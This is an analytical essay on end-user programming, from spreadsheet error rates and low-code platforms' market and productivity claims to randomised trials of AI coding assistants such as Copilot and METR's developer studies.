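Spreadsheets let people build working software without a programmer. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979, followed by Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983 and Microsoft's Excel in 1985. They offered simply a ledger that recalculated its own sums. An accountant could type in figures laid out as on paper, add one formula and get something useful within minutes, without first learning about files or loops. The data, the program and the result were all on the same screen. The accountant did not need the data-processing department's help, though it might have had to pay for the computer.

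People have built spreadsheets on a large scale. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, cites an analysis of spreadsheets that came to light in legal proceedings against the energy company Enron. It found 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas, containing about 20.3 million formula cells, or some 2,200 per spreadsheet. A separate count found 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of two organisations, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each. Many of the formulas would have been copies of one another, but these are still large programs.

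Spreadsheets also contain mistakes. Panko combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets from a written problem. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong. Professional programmers are not much more accurate when they first write code. In four large collections of industrial code inspections, reviewers found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines.

A 3.9% error rate per cell becomes a bigger problem when cells depend on one another. If each of the *n* cells in a chain has the same probability *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that the final figure rests on at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

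| Error rate per cell | Chain of 25 cells | Chain of 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

Even someone who made mistakes a tenth as often as the average participant would get a chain of 100 cells wrong about a third of the time. This calculation does not account for mistakes that cancel out or that the author notices and corrects.

Spreadsheets in real use seem to be about as bad as this implies. Panko gathers 85 intensive inspections, most of them by commercial auditing firms that spent several days on each spreadsheet. They found errors in 94%. But a firm that pays for several days of auditing has probably picked a large or important spreadsheet, perhaps one it already doubted. Kruck and colleagues averaged a dozen studies in 2003 and got 46%. An error also need not affect anybody's decision. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet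 errors* questions how far laboratory results carry over to the workplace, since nobody had watched people develop spreadsheets at work closely enough to see the errors happen. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but even the lower average means that nearly half of spreadsheets contain an error.

The more important finding for later tools is that people miss many errors when they check a spreadsheet. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants in all, people asked to find the errors in a spreadsheet found 60% of them on average. In one of the studies Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors. Each of the three hardest was found by fewer than 10% of the developers, and nobody found all 14. Professional programmers working alone do even worse, catching 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of code, which is why software companies that inspect code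 do it in teams of three to five. Panko concludes that professionals and amateurs make mistakes at similar rates, and that spreadsheets need the same sort of inspection as other software. Hardly any spreadsheets are inspected this way, partly because the people who build them are confident that the spreadsheets are correct.

Many of the errors are also what Brooks would call essential. In one experiment, 45% were errors of logic, where the author had the wrong formula or misunderstood the problem, and 31% were omissions, where the author left out something the answer needed. A tool that prevented all mechanical slips, such as typing mistakes or pointing to the wrong cell, would have removed only 23% of the errors.

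### HyperCard, Visual Basic and Access

Apple released HyperCard in 1987 and included it free with new Macintosh computers. A user made a "stack" of cards, put text, pictures and buttons on each, and attached short scripts with commands such as "go to next card". Apple presented it as a way for ordinary computer owners to make their own programs, and many did, including teachers who made lessons and hobbyists who made catalogues and games. The developers of *Myst*, one of the best-selling computer games of the 1990s, built its original version as HyperCard stacks. But a stack was stored on one Macintosh, and HyperCard could not compete well with the web, where anybody could link pages across the world. Apple lost interest and withdrew the product in 2004.

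Microsoft's Visual Basic, released in 1991, let people draw a window on the screen, drag buttons and boxes into it, and write code only for what should happen when someone clicked. Creating windows had been among the most tedious parts of programming for Windows, so Visual Basic removed a large piece of accidental work. It became very popular with amateurs and professional programmers, especially those who made internal business applications. In 2002 Microsoft replaced it with a version that could not run existing programs without changes, which left many companies with applications that were expensive to move. The closely related Visual Basic for Applications is still part of Excel, where accountants and analysts use it to automate their spreadsheets.

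Access, which Microsoft introduced in 1992, did the same for databases. Its step-by-step "wizards" produced tables, entry forms and printed reports. It suited jobs like the leave tool, where a few dozen people in one office add and look up records. Designing the tables well was the difficult part. If every leave request stores the employee's department, the records will sooner or later show some employees in two departments at once, and the wizards could not be relied on to prevent this. Microsoft still sells Access, which is used mostly by departments and small firms.

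The history of these products shows roughly which ones people adopted, but not how much time those products saved them or how many of the resulting programs people used for long.

### Counting the people who program

The usual evidence that end-user programming succeeded is the number of people who do it. In 1995, the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have 55 million "performers" of end-user programming by 2005. In *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*, Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) found that this prediction relied on undocumented judgments about how many computer users were programmers and how quickly computer use was rising. In a longer version, *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, they conclude that Boehm's number was really an estimate of how many people used computers at work.

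They replaced it with their own projection for 2012, using occupational data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Group in American workplaces, projected for 2012 | Number |
|---|---|
| People who use a computer at work | 90 million |
| People who use spreadsheets or databases | over 55 million |
| People who would describe themselves as programming | over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | under 3 million |

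This 55 million, the figure that Ko and colleagues later cited, matches the earlier one by coincidence and refers to a different group. Scaffidi and colleagues call these people *potential* end-user programmers, because someone who uses a spreadsheet may only be keeping a list of phone numbers in it. If all of them count, amateurs outnumbered professionals by more than eighteen to one. If only the 13 million people who say that they program count, and that figure includes the professionals, roughly ten million amateurs remain, or between three and four for each professional, which is about a fifth of the first ratio.

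Neither ratio measures how much software the two groups produced or how many people used it. An office manager's bonus calculation and the bank's payment system would each add at least one person to the count. Counts of AI users have the same weakness, because someone who once asked for a web page and never looked at it again can easily be counted as a new builder.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

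The tools that spread furthest among people who were not programmers let them work on their own problems and see a result almost immediately, and they could usually tell whether it was useful. People mostly did not use these tools to build software that many strangers depend on, such as airline booking systems, banks' ledgers or operating systems, and apart from rare cases like *Myst*, amateurs did not become suppliers of software to the public. Professionals kept that work, and their numbers went on growing. This precedent suggests that AI will lead to many small programs for one or a few users, and much less change in who makes the software that everybody uses.

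The strongest reason to doubt that earlier tools are a good precedent for coding agents is that their designers limited what each one could do. A reporting package could not update the file it read, and a HyperCard stack could not easily run outside the Macintosh. Users who needed more had to stop or call a programmer. A coding agent writes the same general-purpose languages that professionals use, so what users can build depends instead on how hard a program the agent can write correctly and how well they can tell whether it has done so.

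AI may also reduce the work that Brooks considered essential. Unlike FOCUS, an agent can ask whether employees should be able to cancel approved leave, suggest the usual answer, build it, and write a test for it. Brooks's limit assumes that a new tool removes only accidental work, so it would not hold for a tool that also does a good part of the specification and testing. The user would still have to supply local rules, such as the one about the accounts team.

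Panko's findings can support either side. People are poor at finding errors even in spreadsheets, where they can click on any cell to read its formula, so they will probably find fewer in an application whose code they never open. But amateurs' spreadsheets went uninspected largely because inspection took several people's time, and an agent can review code at very little cost. Three-quarters of the mistakes in that experiment were errors of logic or omission, and whether an agent finds these depends on how much it has been told about what the user wants.

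## Low-code and no-code platforms: growth and productivity claims

The successors to Access and Visual Basic run in a web browser, and most customers pay for them by subscription. Suppliers sold such products for years before the industry settled on a name. Gartner used the label "high-productivity application Platform-as-a-Service", according to GCcollab's *Low Code Application Development*, a Canadian government brief. *Metrics in Low-Code Agile Software Development*, a 2025 research review by Domingues, Monte and Marinho, traces the term "low-code" to Forrester in 2014. Gartner later adopted that term too.

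Low-code and no-code products have quite different customers. Microsoft's Power Platform includes Power Apps for building applications, Power Automate for automating routine steps and Power Pages for websites. It reaches office workers through Microsoft software that their employers already use. OutSystems and Mendix sell mainly to IT departments, where professional programmers use them to build internal systems faster. Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, lets customers extend its product with a visual tool, Flow Builder, or with its own programming language, Apex. Airtable is a database with a spreadsheet-like interface. Bubble is a no-code platform popular with people starting small online businesses.

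User figures for these products mostly count people who open the applications. Microsoft's *Millions of hours saved, 50% faster app development, and 206% ROI achieved* reports that applications built with Power Apps have 25 million monthly users. In April 2025, the company told investors that the whole Power Platform had 56 million monthly users, up 27% in a year. Neither number measures how many people had built anything, since an application that one person builds to manage leave in an office of twenty adds about twenty users.

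Surveys of programmers don't fill the gap. Forrester's *low-code platforms*, a page on the firm's research, reports that 87% of enterprise developers use low-code for at least some of their work. Forrester (2024), a study for Microsoft, reports that 89% had spent some time on a low-code platform in the past year, and that 79% use low-code, no-code or process automation tools. Low-code users can't outnumber the users of all three kinds of tool together, so Forrester must have worded the questions differently or asked different people. A programmer who spent one afternoon in Power Apps would count towards the 89%.

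### Why market estimates differ

Market research firms including Gartner (2021, 2022) and IDC (2023) have forecast how much customers would spend on low-code products. AppMaster, a low-code vendor, repeats another Gartner figure in *Low-code Development Technologies Predicted to Achieve $44.5 Billion Market Value by 2026*.

| Forecaster | Year forecast | Market size |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2021 | 2021 | $13.8 billion |
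| Gartner, December 2022 | 2023 | $26.9 billion |
| Gartner, quoted by AppMaster | 2026 | $44.5 billion |
| IDC, January 2023 | 2026 | $21.0 billion |
| Forrester, January 2024 | 2028 | close to $50 billion |

Gartner expected growth of 19.6% in 2023, which implies a market of about $22.5 billion in 2022. That is 63% more than its forecast for 2021, although both releases put annual growth at only about 20%. Most of the jump must therefore come from counting more products or revising earlier years. A copy of the February 2021 release on a Thai news site, also credited to Gartner, gives a different forecast for 2021, $11.3 billion.

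*Gartner called it*, a blog post by the vendor Ninox, lists what Gartner includes in its low-code total. Besides platforms for building applications, the total covers robotic process automation, which imitates a person's clicks and typing, and integration services, which pass data between programs a company already owns. A company can spend a lot on these two without any employee building an application. Ninox says application platforms earned close to $10 billion in 2023, up about 25%. That would be a little over a third of Gartner's total. Gartner forecast the same numbers in December 2022, so the post appears to present a forecast as a result.

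IDC's estimate for 2026 is less than half of Gartner's, although its category, "low-code, no-code, and intelligent developer technologies", sounds at least as broad. The two firms' estimates had diverged well before then, since IDC's growth rate of 17.8% a year implies a market of only $9.3 billion in 2021. Vendors also have a reason to move products into whichever category is growing. An essay on the software architecture site Architect Elevator argues that a fashionable label attracts suppliers who rename what they already sell, and that turning free text into a structured format doesn't make anyone more productive.

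Even the largest estimate is small compared with total IT spending. Domingues and colleagues cite a Gartner forecast of $5.61 trillion for all IT spending in 2025, which includes hardware and services. Gartner's $44.5 billion for low-code in 2026 is about 0.8% of that total.

### Forecasts of how much software would be low-code

Gartner forecast in 2021 that 70% of new applications developed by organisations would use low-code or no-code technologies by 2025, up from less than 25% in 2020. An earlier Gartner forecast was that low-code would account for 65% of application development by 2024. *I challenged low-code with code* (2021), a post by a programmer at the software consultancy Solita, quoted that forecast.

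The market figures measure spending and Forrester's 87% is a share of developers, so neither can confirm or refute the 70% forecast. Checking it would require counting new applications inside companies, and most companies don't keep such a count. The result would also depend on how small programs were counted. If a company's staff make 70 simple forms in Power Apps in a year while its programmers write 30 large systems by hand, low-code accounts for 70% of new applications, even if the 30 systems take 95% of the working hours. A handwritten system that sends one approval through Power Automate could arguably count as well, since it "uses" low-code.

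So the forecast may have come true in a sense that provides little evidence about who builds important software. The spending figures fit this reading, since 70% of new applications could account for under 1% of IT spending only if most were cheap.

### Google App Maker

Google offered a low-code product, App Maker, to business and education customers of its office suite. According to VentureBeat's *Google will shut down App Maker on January 19, 2021*, it became generally available in June 2018. On 27 January 2020, Google (2020) announced that it would close the product because of "low usage". Customers could not create new applications after 15 April 2020, and existing ones stopped working on 19 January 2021.

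App Maker came with a suite its customers already paid for, and the company behind it had plenty of money to improve it. Few customers used it, so easy access to a building tool isn't enough to make people build. An office that made a tool for managing leave in App Maker's first month had to replace it within 31 months, even if it worked well.

*Low-Code and No-Code with BESSER to Create and Deploy Smart Web Applications* (Alfonso, Sulejmani and colleagues, 2026) lists vendor lock-in and little or no access to the generated code among the drawbacks of commercial platforms. Customers need the code to move an application to another server, and without it they may be left with only their data. Malo and colleagues count lock-in as a disadvantage of buying software rather than building it, but companies that build on someone else's platform face it too.

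### How Forrester reached a 206% return

Vendors often support their claims with a commissioned study of return on investment, meaning benefits minus costs, divided by costs. In its July 2024 study of Power Apps, part of its "Total Economic Impact" series, Forrester calculated a return of 206% over three years. It published nearly all the arithmetic, so readers can see where the number comes from.

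Microsoft commissioned the study from Forrester, supplied the customers' names and commented on the draft, but Forrester kept editorial control. Forrester interviewed five people at four organisations, each with at least 25,000 employees. Microsoft mentions 13 interviewees in its announcement, but the other eight came from companies that Forrester asked about other parts of the Power Platform.

Forrester then combined the answers into one imaginary company with 30,000 employees and $10 billion in annual revenue. The company trains 200 professional programmers and 1,800 citizen developers to use Power Apps. Forrester assumed that high- or medium-impact applications would reach 22% of employees in the first year, 44% in the second and 66% in the third.

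The largest benefit is time saved by people who use the applications. Forrester concluded from the interviews that a high-impact application saves each user 250 hours a year, more than six working weeks, and a medium-impact one saves 10. It assumed that a fifth of the affected employees have a high-impact application. In the third year, therefore, 3,960 people with high-impact applications save 990,000 hours, and 15,840 with medium-impact ones save 158,400.

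Forrester values an hour at $40 and assumes that employees put half of the saved time to productive use. On these assumptions, the saved hours are worth $23.0 million, or $19.5 million after a 15% reduction for risk. Over three years, this benefit is worth $31.3 million, discounted at 10% a year.

The other benefit comes from professional programmers. The 200 programmers spend 75% of their time on internal applications, Power Apps halves that time, and half of the time saved goes to productive work. At $175,500 a year per programmer, that productive time is worth $6.6 million a year, which Forrester cuts by 10% for risk. After that cut, the present value over three years is $14.7 million.

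The two benefits total $46.1 million, and Forrester estimates the costs at $15.1 million. The net benefit is $31.0 million, or 206% of the costs. Licences make up three-quarters of the costs, at $12 a month per employee, or $4.3 million a year, before a 5% allowance for risk. The rest pays for set-up, training and four programmers who manage the system.

Much of this depends on Forrester's assumption that high-impact applications save 250 hours. The table shows the return if they save less time and Forrester's other assumptions stay the same.

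| Hours saved per year by each high-impact user | Three-year return |
|---|---|
| 250 | 206% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 50 | 62% |
| 0 | 26% |

The investment still pays off in the bottom row, because the programmers' time alone nearly covers the costs. But the return falls by more than half if the four companies Microsoft picked were unusually successful and 100 hours is a better estimate. Forrester made reductions for risk and assumed that half of the saved time is wasted, but these general allowances don't measure how typical the interviewees were.

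The study also leaves out the time that citizen developers spend making, testing and repairing applications, counting only twelve hours of training for each of them. If all 1,800 spent two hours a week on this work for fifty weeks, it would cost $7.2 million a year at Forrester's rate of $40 an hour, more than the study's total costs of $5.3 million for the third year. The calculation also omits applications that people abandon or that give wrong answers.

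Forrester counts citizen developers only as a training cost. It calculates users' savings from the number of people affected and programmers' savings from the number of programmers, so the return would be slightly higher if the company got the same applications without training any citizen developers. The study therefore can't show whether citizen developers or professional programmers built the software that saved the time.

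Forrester has reported similar returns for related products, including 224% for the whole Power Platform (Forrester, 2024) and 197% for Power Pages. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact of Microsoft Power Automate* reports 248% for a hypothetical company of the same size that also uses Power Apps. Studies based on customers who kept the product and agreed to talk about it will rarely find a loss.

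### How much faster low-code is

Claims about speed are often much larger than the gains in these studies. Domingues and colleagues quote OutSystems promising better applications "10x faster", and a smaller vendor, Genio, promising up to ten times the speed with a tenth of the resources. *The Impacts of Low/No-Code Development on Digital Transformation and Software Development* (2021) cites a 2016 Forrester report in which most companies using low-code said it had sped up releases by 5 to 10 times. By contrast, Forrester assumes in its calculation for Power Apps that the work takes half as long. In its study of OutSystems, Forrester says programmers at another imaginary company build applications 60% faster.

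A survey of more than 3,300 IT professionals by the low-code vendor OutSystems, for its 2019 report, also suggests a modest gain. Low-code users delivered 68% of their web applications within four months, compared with 57% for other respondents. For mobile applications, the figures were 64% and 49%.

These percentages can be converted into speeds only roughly, if we assume that each unfinished project has the same chance of being finished in any given month. On that assumption, the survey results imply that low-code teams worked about 1.35 times as fast on web applications and 1.5 times as fast on mobile ones. If they had worked five times as fast, they would have delivered almost 99% of their web applications within four months. Teams may also have chosen low-code for easier projects, which would make the true effect smaller.

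In the most direct independent test, published in 2022, the Portuguese researchers Trigo, Varajão and Almeida had two programmers build the same application, one in OutSystems and the other in Python with Django, a free set of components for building websites. They concluded that low-code was significantly faster for both building and maintaining the application. Almeida's 2021 master's thesis, *Produtividade no desenvolvimento de software*, which Trigo and Varajão supervised, gives the hours for what appears to be the same experiment.

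The application managed projects and tasks, with different permissions for administrators, project managers and staff. The programmers worked from the same specification and screen designs, and the researchers recorded them on video. After finishing the application, the programmers received a set of changes they hadn't seen before, such as letting several people share a task and adding pages of performance indicators.

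| Work | OutSystems | Django and Python | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the application | 11.9 hours | 38.4 hours | 3.2 |
| Making the later changes | 3.9 hours | 9.6 hours | 2.5 |

OutSystems supplied log-in and log-out automatically, so those features took no time. The Django programmer spent 15.6 hours on set-up and other work outside the features, compared with about 3.5 hours, including testing, for the OutSystems programmer. This difference accounts for nearly half of the 26-hour gap. Later changes needed little such work, which helps explain why OutSystems' advantage shrank.

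Because only one person used each tool, the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the programmer. The OutSystems programmer had two years' experience with the product and the Django programmer had five years with Django, but experience is a poor measure of speed. If one of them was naturally twice as fast as the other, the real advantage in building could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.4 times. Almeida lists the programmers' profiles as a limitation and notes that the thesis did not account for quality. For the published research, at least two researchers compared the results with the specification and looked for errors, and the differences were too small to change the conclusion.

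In 2023 the same researchers published a follow-up that added a third tool, which needs almost no code. They again recruited one skilled programmer per tool, so the comparison has the same weakness. It also measures only hours and leaves out licence costs. IEEE Computer Society's *The Productivity Debate* (2023), a summary of the earlier experiment, notes that low-code licences usually cost more than conventional tools, many of which are free.

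Experiments with more people have found smaller differences. Alfonso and colleagues describe low-code as the latest version of model-driven development, in which people draw a model of a system and software turns it into code. In the experiment that *In Search of Evidence* reports, a small set of student classes built two web applications, one by hand and one with an industrial tool of this kind. Effort and productivity did not differ significantly, although quality was less affected by slight changes in conditions when students used the tool. *A Family of Experiments to Compare Two Model-Driven Development Tools* combined seven replications with 56 sample units. Software built with the tools met the requirements significantly better than conventionally coded software. Students who are new to a tool may gain less from it than experts do, so these results can be consistent with the Portuguese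 one.

At the other extreme, *Traditional vs low code development* reports one system that took 888 hours by conventional methods and 47.5 hours with low-code, about 95% less. WebRatio makes one of the tools used in the student experiments. Its *Low-Code and digital innovation* uses industry benchmark data to put conventional programming at 8.3 hours per function point, a unit of what the software does for its users, and low-code at 1.8. That is a 78% reduction, not the 460% decrease in costs that WebRatio reports. The benchmark compares different completed projects rather than the same application built twice, so easier projects could account for some of the difference.

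The estimates range from no measurable gain to a nearly nineteenfold one. A gain of two or three times is plausible for a skilled user building a standard business application with forms, lists and permissions. Solita's programmer argued that ready-made open-source components can do much of what low-code does, which would reduce low-code's advantage. Unusual requirements should also reduce it, since the platform has fewer ready-made parts for them.

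Like the COBOL comparisons of the 1980s, these tests don't measure the gain for people who can't program. Kermanchi (2022), in *Developer Experience in Low-Code Versus Traditional Development Platforms*, compared Salesforce's Flow Builder with its Apex language and found that programming experience mattered strongly. Silva and Avelino (2024), in *Evaluation of low code and no code platforms*, built a waste collection prototype in OutSystems and in Bubble. The difficulties they listed included limited functionality, dependence on the platform and the need for technical expertise.

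There is even less evidence that platforms improve a company's results. Domingues and colleagues searched 1,369 references and found 17 studies that measured some aspect of low-code development. Eight measured development time, and others measured, for example, errors, memory use or how often people asked questions online. None of the review's categories covers the sales, costs or profits of firms that adopted a platform. Simply comparing adopters with other firms wouldn't show whether platforms improve results, because firms with capable IT departments may be more likely both to adopt low-code and to do well.

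### Low-code after AI

Parts of these comparisons are out of date because the Django programmer worked without an AI agent. If an agent had removed all the set-up work and halved the time for everything else, the job would have taken 11.4 hours, slightly less than the 11.9 hours in OutSystems. This is a reasonable guess at what an agent might save, because setting up a database and adapting standard log-in code are common, well-documented tasks. The OutSystems programmer could use AI too, but would have less routine work to remove.

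Platform makers have responded by adding AI builders. Forrester predicted in 2024 that "application generation" platforms would combine AI help with analysis, coding, security, testing and delivery, for both low-code and handwritten software. Microsoft has a vibe-coding version of Power Apps, and Airtable relaunched its product in June 2025 around an assistant that builds applications through conversation. Salesforce introduced Agentforce Vibes later that year. Forrester's study of OutSystems lists AI among the reasons for faster development but does not separate its effect from that of templates and reusable components.

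AI can also be part of the finished application. Alfonso and colleagues' BESSER, a free open-source platform, lets a user draw three linked models, one for the data, one for the screens and one for a chatbot. In their example, a library's website has a chatbot that answers common questions. The user defines the situations the chatbot can be in and what it may do in each, and BESSER generates the code and puts the site online, typically within a few minutes. The user keeps the code, which avoids the problem App Maker's customers had.

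*Software Development using Low-Code Platforms or AI-Assistants* (2026) compares several teams that built the same web application over 13 weeks, using a low-code platform, a low-code platform with AI, or AI assistants with ordinary code. Low-code with AI gave the most efficient and predictable development. However, this was a case study of one application that relied partly on the teams' own impressions, and differences between the teams could explain some of the result. AI assistants have also been improving faster than visual platforms, so the ranking may not last.

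*An Empirical Study on Low Code Programming* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed three years of discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. People used traditional low-code tools and language models for similar purposes, but the two differed in their scope and limitations, and in how people used them at each stage of building software, particularly implementation.

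Cito and Bork (2025), in *Lost in Code Generation*, argue that AI partly fulfils old promises of low-code and citizen development that earlier methods never fully met, because users can describe what they want without learning a platform's abstractions. In their view, this also removes a useful description of the application that its builder can inspect. A low-code platform provides one in the form of tables, screens and rules, while a prompt-to-app builder can produce code without one. For example, a manager using a low-code leave tool can open the list of roles to see who can read sickness records. If the tool were generated code, the manager might have to trust a summary from the AI that wrote it.

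Cito and Bork propose having software recover such models from the finished code, so that people and AI agents can check them. In one example, the recovered model shows that an application contacts a paid outside service before checking whether the user has a subscription. The creator confirms that this is wrong, and an agent repairs the code and retests it. The recovered model may be incomplete or make accidental behaviour look intentional, so a person still has to confirm what the rule should be. If this works well, generated software will gain one of the main advantages of low-code.

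Prompt-to-app builders probably threaten the simplest no-code products most. Someone who would have learned Bubble to start a small online business can now describe the idea to Lovable or Replit and get a working site. Such a customer has no company database to connect and no IT department to satisfy. Since these builders also attract people who would never have used a low-code product, their user numbers don't measure how many customers they have taken from low-code and no-code products.

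Large companies have more reasons to stay on their platforms, which already connect to staff accounts and company data and let administrators see who has built what. But licences account for three-quarters of the costs in Forrester's Power Apps study, and ordinary code written by an agent doesn't need a licence for each user. The study's imaginary company pays $4.3 million a year for licences, enough for about 24 programmers at Forrester's salary of $175,500. A real company of that size could reasonably ask whether 24 programmers with coding agents could build and maintain the same applications. Even if it decides not to try, it can use the comparison to bargain for cheaper licences.

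## Experiments with professional programmers

With only one programmer per tool, Trigo and colleagues couldn't separate the tool's effect from the person's. A company that compares staff who use AI with staff who don't has a similar problem, because keen programmers often take up new tools first and may already have been faster. A randomised trial assigns AI use by chance. If the groups are large enough, they will be roughly alike in programming speed and in ways nobody thought to measure, so most of the gap between them must come from the tool.

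Programmers differ so much in speed that few trials of AI coding tools have been large enough to give a precise answer. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the result is not "statistically significant", so the tool may have made no difference. Some papers give a standard error instead; the interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

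### A web server in JavaScript

The most widely quoted result comes from an experiment run in May and June 2022, just before GitHub released Copilot to the public. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers through the website Upwork and asked them to write a very simple web server. It had to read a request for a page and return the right reply, such as a 404 error if the page didn't exist. They randomly assigned 45 of the programmers to use Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. The other 50 worked as usual and could search the internet. The job was complete when the code passed twelve automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

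Thirty-five people finished in each group, taking 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time, with a confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Leaving out the four slowest people, all in the group without Copilot, did not change the conclusion.

Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot. The task is a bigger reason for caution, because it was small, it started from an almost empty project, and the internet is full of similar code for an AI model to learn from. The comparison also covers only the people who finished, and because 25 dropped out, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. If Copilot helped some weak programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would make its benefit look smaller than it was.

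*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a smaller gain, about 21%, from a trial inside Google. However, *Echoes of AI* (2025), which describes a later trial on maintaining AI-assisted code, notes that this gain was not statistically significant after controlling for developers' proficiency and their familiarity with the task.

### Copilot at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied programmers' ordinary work instead of a set task. Between 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave a randomly chosen group of its programmers access to Copilot before the rest. The researchers counted the pull requests each programmer completed per week. *Management Science* later published the study.

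Many people ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks, and two reminder e-mails months later raised the figure to 42.5%. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't preserves the benefit of randomisation, but it dilutes the effect, because people who never opened Copilot can't have gained from it. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in Copilot use. If the offer raised the share using Copilot by 40 percentage points and the number of tasks completed by 10%, the estimated gain for people who used Copilot because of the offer would be 10% divided by 0.4, or 25%. This calculation also magnifies any chance differences between the groups, so the standard errors are large.

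| Company | Developers | Change in completed tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 320 | +18% | 19 |
| Anonymous manufacturer | 3,054 | +54% | 43 |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | 10 |

(The three company samples add up to 5,120, somewhat more than the number in the combined analysis.)

The combined interval runs from about 6% to 46%, and only the Microsoft result is clearly above zero on its own. Before the trial, the average programmer there completed 0.86 pull requests a week, so a gain of 27% is about one more every four weeks. Cui and colleagues also made a comparison that relied partly on when people chose to start using Copilot, which gave a combined gain of 6%, with a standard error below 2 percentage points. They find the randomised estimate more credible, but its interval only just includes 6%, so the data are still consistent with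 a gain nearer 6% than 26%.

Another trial, at Accenture, was abandoned because the company laid off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was a 39% drop in completed tasks, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial would lower the combined gain to 21%.

The quality of the code is harder to judge. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after people adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the rate at which code compiled successfully fell by about 17%. Less experienced programmers at Microsoft gained more and were more likely to use the tool. By the end of the period, 82% of the more recent hires had tried it, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff. Peng and colleagues had found weaker signs of the same pattern among freelancers.

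Pull requests vary in size, which could distort all these figures. Cui and colleagues argue that habits within an organisation keep the size fairly stable. But AI could change those habits. If programmers started to split one change into three, for instance, the count would rise without any more work getting done.

### METR's first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) by fixing the tasks in advance. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The programmers listed jobs waiting in their own projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each job, whether AI was allowed. Because each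 person did some jobs with AI and some without, the trial could produce a usable result with few people.

The 246 jobs took two hours on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, though they could also work without AI.

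Programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning who read a description of the trial forecast savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Becker and colleagues watched recordings of the programmers' screens. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Someone with five years on a project knows where a change belongs and which unwritten standards it must meet, and the AI of early 2025 often lacked that knowledge. The researchers tested 21 possible explanations and found support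 for five, including the programmers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects, but they warn that the evidence for any single one is limited. They say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

On tasks forecast to take the same time, programmers wrote 47% more lines of code when AI was allowed, even though AI slowed them down. Measuring productivity by lines of code would therefore have wrongly shown a large gain.

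### The follow-up and the people who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they don't trust them. Ten programmers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and newer projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks across 143 projects.

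| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero. The returning programmers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it, but there were only ten of them, and they had different tasks as well as better tools.

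METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial lost some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More programmers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

A trial can miss the time AI saves if programmers withhold the jobs it speeds up. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take four hours by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them but makes no difference to the others. Using AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 30, a saving of 25%. If the programmer withholds the five jobs that AI speeds up, the trial includes only the other five and measures no saving.

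Other problems affected the remaining work. One programmer didn't complete any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. If programmers tend to abandon tasks that go slowly without AI, the average time without AI will be too short, and AI will seem less useful than it is. Programmers who used agents often worked on something else while the agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Programmers who left because of the pay cut weren't necessarily enthusiastic about AI, so their absence could bias the result in either direction.

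METR judges that only a minority of programmers and tasks are missing from the data, which limits the bias, although the missing programmers are probably among the heaviest AI users. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as a sign that recent models cause "material acceleration", and calls the trial method unreliable. The claim of acceleration relies heavily on what programmers told METR, since the measurements alone are compatible with no gain.

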